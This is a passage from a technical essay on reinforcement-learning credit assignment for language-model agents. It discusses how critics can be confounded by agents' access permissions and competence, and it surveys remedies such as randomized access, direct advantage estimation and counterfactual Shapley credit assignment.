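One critic can then store the values of many policies and estimate a new policy's value from its similarity to them. In practice, the critic receives a short numerical description of the policy. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) compares several such designs. One describes a policy by its actions in a set of probe states, while others use the policy's parameters. Some designs change the policy in ways the critic estimates would raise its value. The PPO version of the 2020 method uses the critic only to estimate values and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged, so it would fit more easily into existing training. Much of the earlier work on these critics used comparatively small systems.

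*V0*'s list of past successes and failures is another such description. The tests behind the list should use fixed access, because a deployment record also reflects the help an agent had. The record can reflect luck as well. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* points out that when success makes further success more likely, two equal people can expect different futures once one of them happens to succeed. A deployment record could therefore make one of two equally competent agents look better.

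Identifying the policy requires a round of tests for each checkpoint. In the worked example, ten test tasks would identify it correctly about 91% of the time, and 25 tasks about 98%. The higher accuracy matters because nearly half of the false gap remains at 90%. Policies closer in competence are harder to tell apart, though they also cause less confounding.

Even a perfect description of the policy doesn't remove confounding by task difficulty or user skill, and it can't supply cases missing from the records.

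### Hiding influence from the critic

A developer could instead delete the permission list from the critic's input. This takes almost no effort, but other signs of access remain. If the agent's tool use reveals its access 90% of the time, a critic given the tool use but not the permissions or the policy would still learn about 19 points of the original 24-point gap.

Choosing what to hide is a separate problem. De Haan and colleagues searched for the true causes of an expert's actions by questioning the expert or by running policies and observing their rewards. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) requires only the ability to choose how each demonstration starts.

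They tested the idea on two simulated tasks. In CartPole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Reacher it moves a two-jointed arm to a target. Each image also displayed the expert's previous action, as the color of a square in CartPole and as the position of a red dot in Reacher. A policy that copied the displayed action would repeat the brake-light mistake.

The method first trains a network to compress each image into a few separate features. It then starts the expert from many randomly chosen states and tests statistically whether each feature depends on some part of the starting state, and whether the expert's next few actions depend on that same part. If no part of the starting state passes both tests, the method hides the feature. The tests work best at the start of a run because almost everything later shares a common cause in earlier events. Choosing the starting state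 at random removes the remaining link between that state and other features.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and under their assumptions, the method almost never hides a feature that the expert really uses. Policies trained this way did much better than ordinary cloning in both tasks, averaged over five runs. They came close to policies trained on images where a person had covered the display, but a gap remained in Reacher, probably because the network had not fully separated the red dot from the rest of the image, so hiding one feature left traces in others.

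Access permissions would be a harder case. They affect what an agent can do, so a test for causal relevance should keep them. But the method can only keep a feature or hide it, so it would keep the confounded association along with the real effect.

### Training the critic on randomized access

It would be better to choose the starting permissions for tasks at random and train the critic on the results. Access would then be independent of competence, so even a critic without information about the policy would learn the right average effect of access, whether that is zero or 5 points.

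Mixing a few randomized tasks into ordinary records achieves little. If 10% of the worked example's tasks had random access, with equal chances of broad and narrow, the gap would fall only from 24 points to about 22. The critic needs some way to treat those tasks differently. One option is to train on everything and then subtract the bonus that the trial measured:

V_corrected(s) = V(s) − b·I(s)

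where I is again 1 for broad access and 0 for narrow. This is cheap, but it corrects only the average. If the right to run tests adds 15 points on software repairs and nothing on documentation, the critic needs a separate correction for each kind of task.

Another option is to give the critic an input indicating whether access was assigned at random. It can then learn most of the task from the full records and the effect of access from the randomized ones. When computing advantages, the developer sets this input to "random" for every state. This seems promising, but nobody appears to have tested it on language-model agents. It would also need enough randomized tasks for the critic to learn that the two kinds of record differ. Neither option covers permissions that the trial left out for safety.

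### Observed returns and group averages

A developer can leave the critic as it is and make the policy update rely on it less. If the update uses observed returns, with the critic only as a baseline, a false bonus in the baseline cancels on average, but the update is noisier and must wait for the outcome.

Whether bootstrapping less hurts performance depends on the setting. Setting λ to 1 hurt performance on mathematics in the VC-PPO experiments. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite across 47 Atari games. Their agent scored 2.79 on their summary measure when it learned from 16 steps of real rewards before relying on its own prediction, but only 1.05 with a single step, the largest drop from any component they removed. They conclude that the bias from bootstrapping far outweighed the noise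 from using more real rewards. Sixteen steps is a small part of a long task, so this result supports reducing bootstrapping but not necessarily eliminating it.

Group averages remove the need for a critic, but using them for a customer's request requires rebuilding the customer's situation in a test environment. Zhang and colleagues also note that the rewards within a group are often all the same, in which case the group provides no training signal. With groups of eight attempts, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time on a task will succeed on every attempt in 17% of groups. If it succeeds 2% of the time, 85% of groups will contain only failures.

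### Comparing an action with its alternatives

More precise methods are designed to separate the effect of one action from everything else that contributed to the result. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) shows that an action's advantage can be interpreted as its causal effect. The method learns advantages directly instead of subtracting one value estimate from another. It requires the estimated advantages in each state to average to zero over the policy's choices. It outperformed GAE in most cases across three groups of test environments.

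Pan and Schölkopf extend the method to records from other policies by dividing a return into three parts:

G = V^π(s₀) + Σ_t γ^t · (A_t + B_t)

V^π(s₀) is the value of the starting state, A_t is the advantage of each action, and B_t is the luck in how the environment responded. Separating these terms could remove confounding by competence. Suppose a task depends on choosing the right fix, which the strong policy does 80% of the time and the weak one 40%. To evaluate the weak policy, the method gives the right fix an advantage of +0.6 and the wrong one −0.4. Subtracting these from the results gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 after a right fix and 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 after a wrong one. Every record then implies a value of 0.4, including the strong policy's records with broad access, so the method credits that policy's successes to its choices and not to its permissions.

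This works only if the recorded actions fully reflect competence. A skilled user or an easy task could still make access look valuable, unless the record also shows the user's skill and the task's difficulty. The other policies must also have covered the situations that the current policy reaches.

On Atari games, one version of the method matched Rainbow, a well-known earlier agent, with a tenth of the data. Ignoring the environment's luck lowered the score from 2.79 to 1.75. But to estimate that luck, the agent has to learn how likely each of the environment's responses is. A small network was enough for Atari, but the replies of users and software tools are much harder to predict. The games also have no equivalent of access that depends on competence, so they don't test the remedy for confounding.

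Counterfactual credit assignment uses what happened later to judge an earlier action. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) adds information from the rest of the attempt to the baseline. If a server failed halfway through a task, a baseline that includes the failure keeps the update from penalizing the agent's actions for it. The paper requires that this information reveal nothing about the agent's actions, because otherwise the baseline could cancel credit that an action deserves. The outcome of a request for access would usually fail this condition, because it reveals that the agent made the request.

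Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, replay a recorded attempt, replacing some of its actions with fresh choices from a baseline policy and simulating what would have followed. As long as the replay matches the original, it reuses the same chance events, which removes luck from the comparison. The method then divides the difference in return among the actions using Shapley values, a rule from game theory. The rule averages each action's contribution over different combinations of the others, so a request for access that changed nothing would receive no credit.

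One of their tests closely resembles the problem of access. The agent's first action determines which of two branches it enters. On the "skill" branch, its final action determines whether it earns 1 or 0, and on the "luck" branch, a coin flip does. Each attempt lasts 100 steps. Without added noise, several earlier methods did as well as the new method or better. With moderate noise added to every reward, the new method succeeded more often than all the others, while standard PPO failed.

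Each replay takes as many simulated steps as the original attempt. In the skill-and-luck test, one replay per attempt doubled the steps per attempt, but the method needed at most a quarter as many attempts. In a second test, only a long sequence of correct actions earned the full reward. With 16 replays per attempt, the method needed fewer attempts than competing methods there, but not fewer simulated steps. The method needs an environment that can restart from the middle of a task, which rules out most live work for customers.

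The critic's error can return here too. To save computation, the method can replace the end of a replay with a critic's prediction. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting error in an action's credit is at most

2γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ) × the critic's largest error

With γ = 1 and any λ below 1, this limit is twice the critic's largest error. A critic that overrates access by 24 points could therefore distort the credit for a request by up to 48 points, although the actual distortion may be much smaller, and full replays avoid it.

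A replay also can't make up for a lack of variety in the policy. Li and colleagues normally use the current policy as the baseline, so if it asks for access in 99% of tasks, the replacement for a request is nearly always another request. A request that lowers success by 2 points would then receive an average credit of only −0.02 points. A baseline that never asks would reveal the full 2-point loss. But by Li and colleagues' theorem, the choice of baseline doesn't change the average policy update, so the policy would unlearn the request no faster on average.
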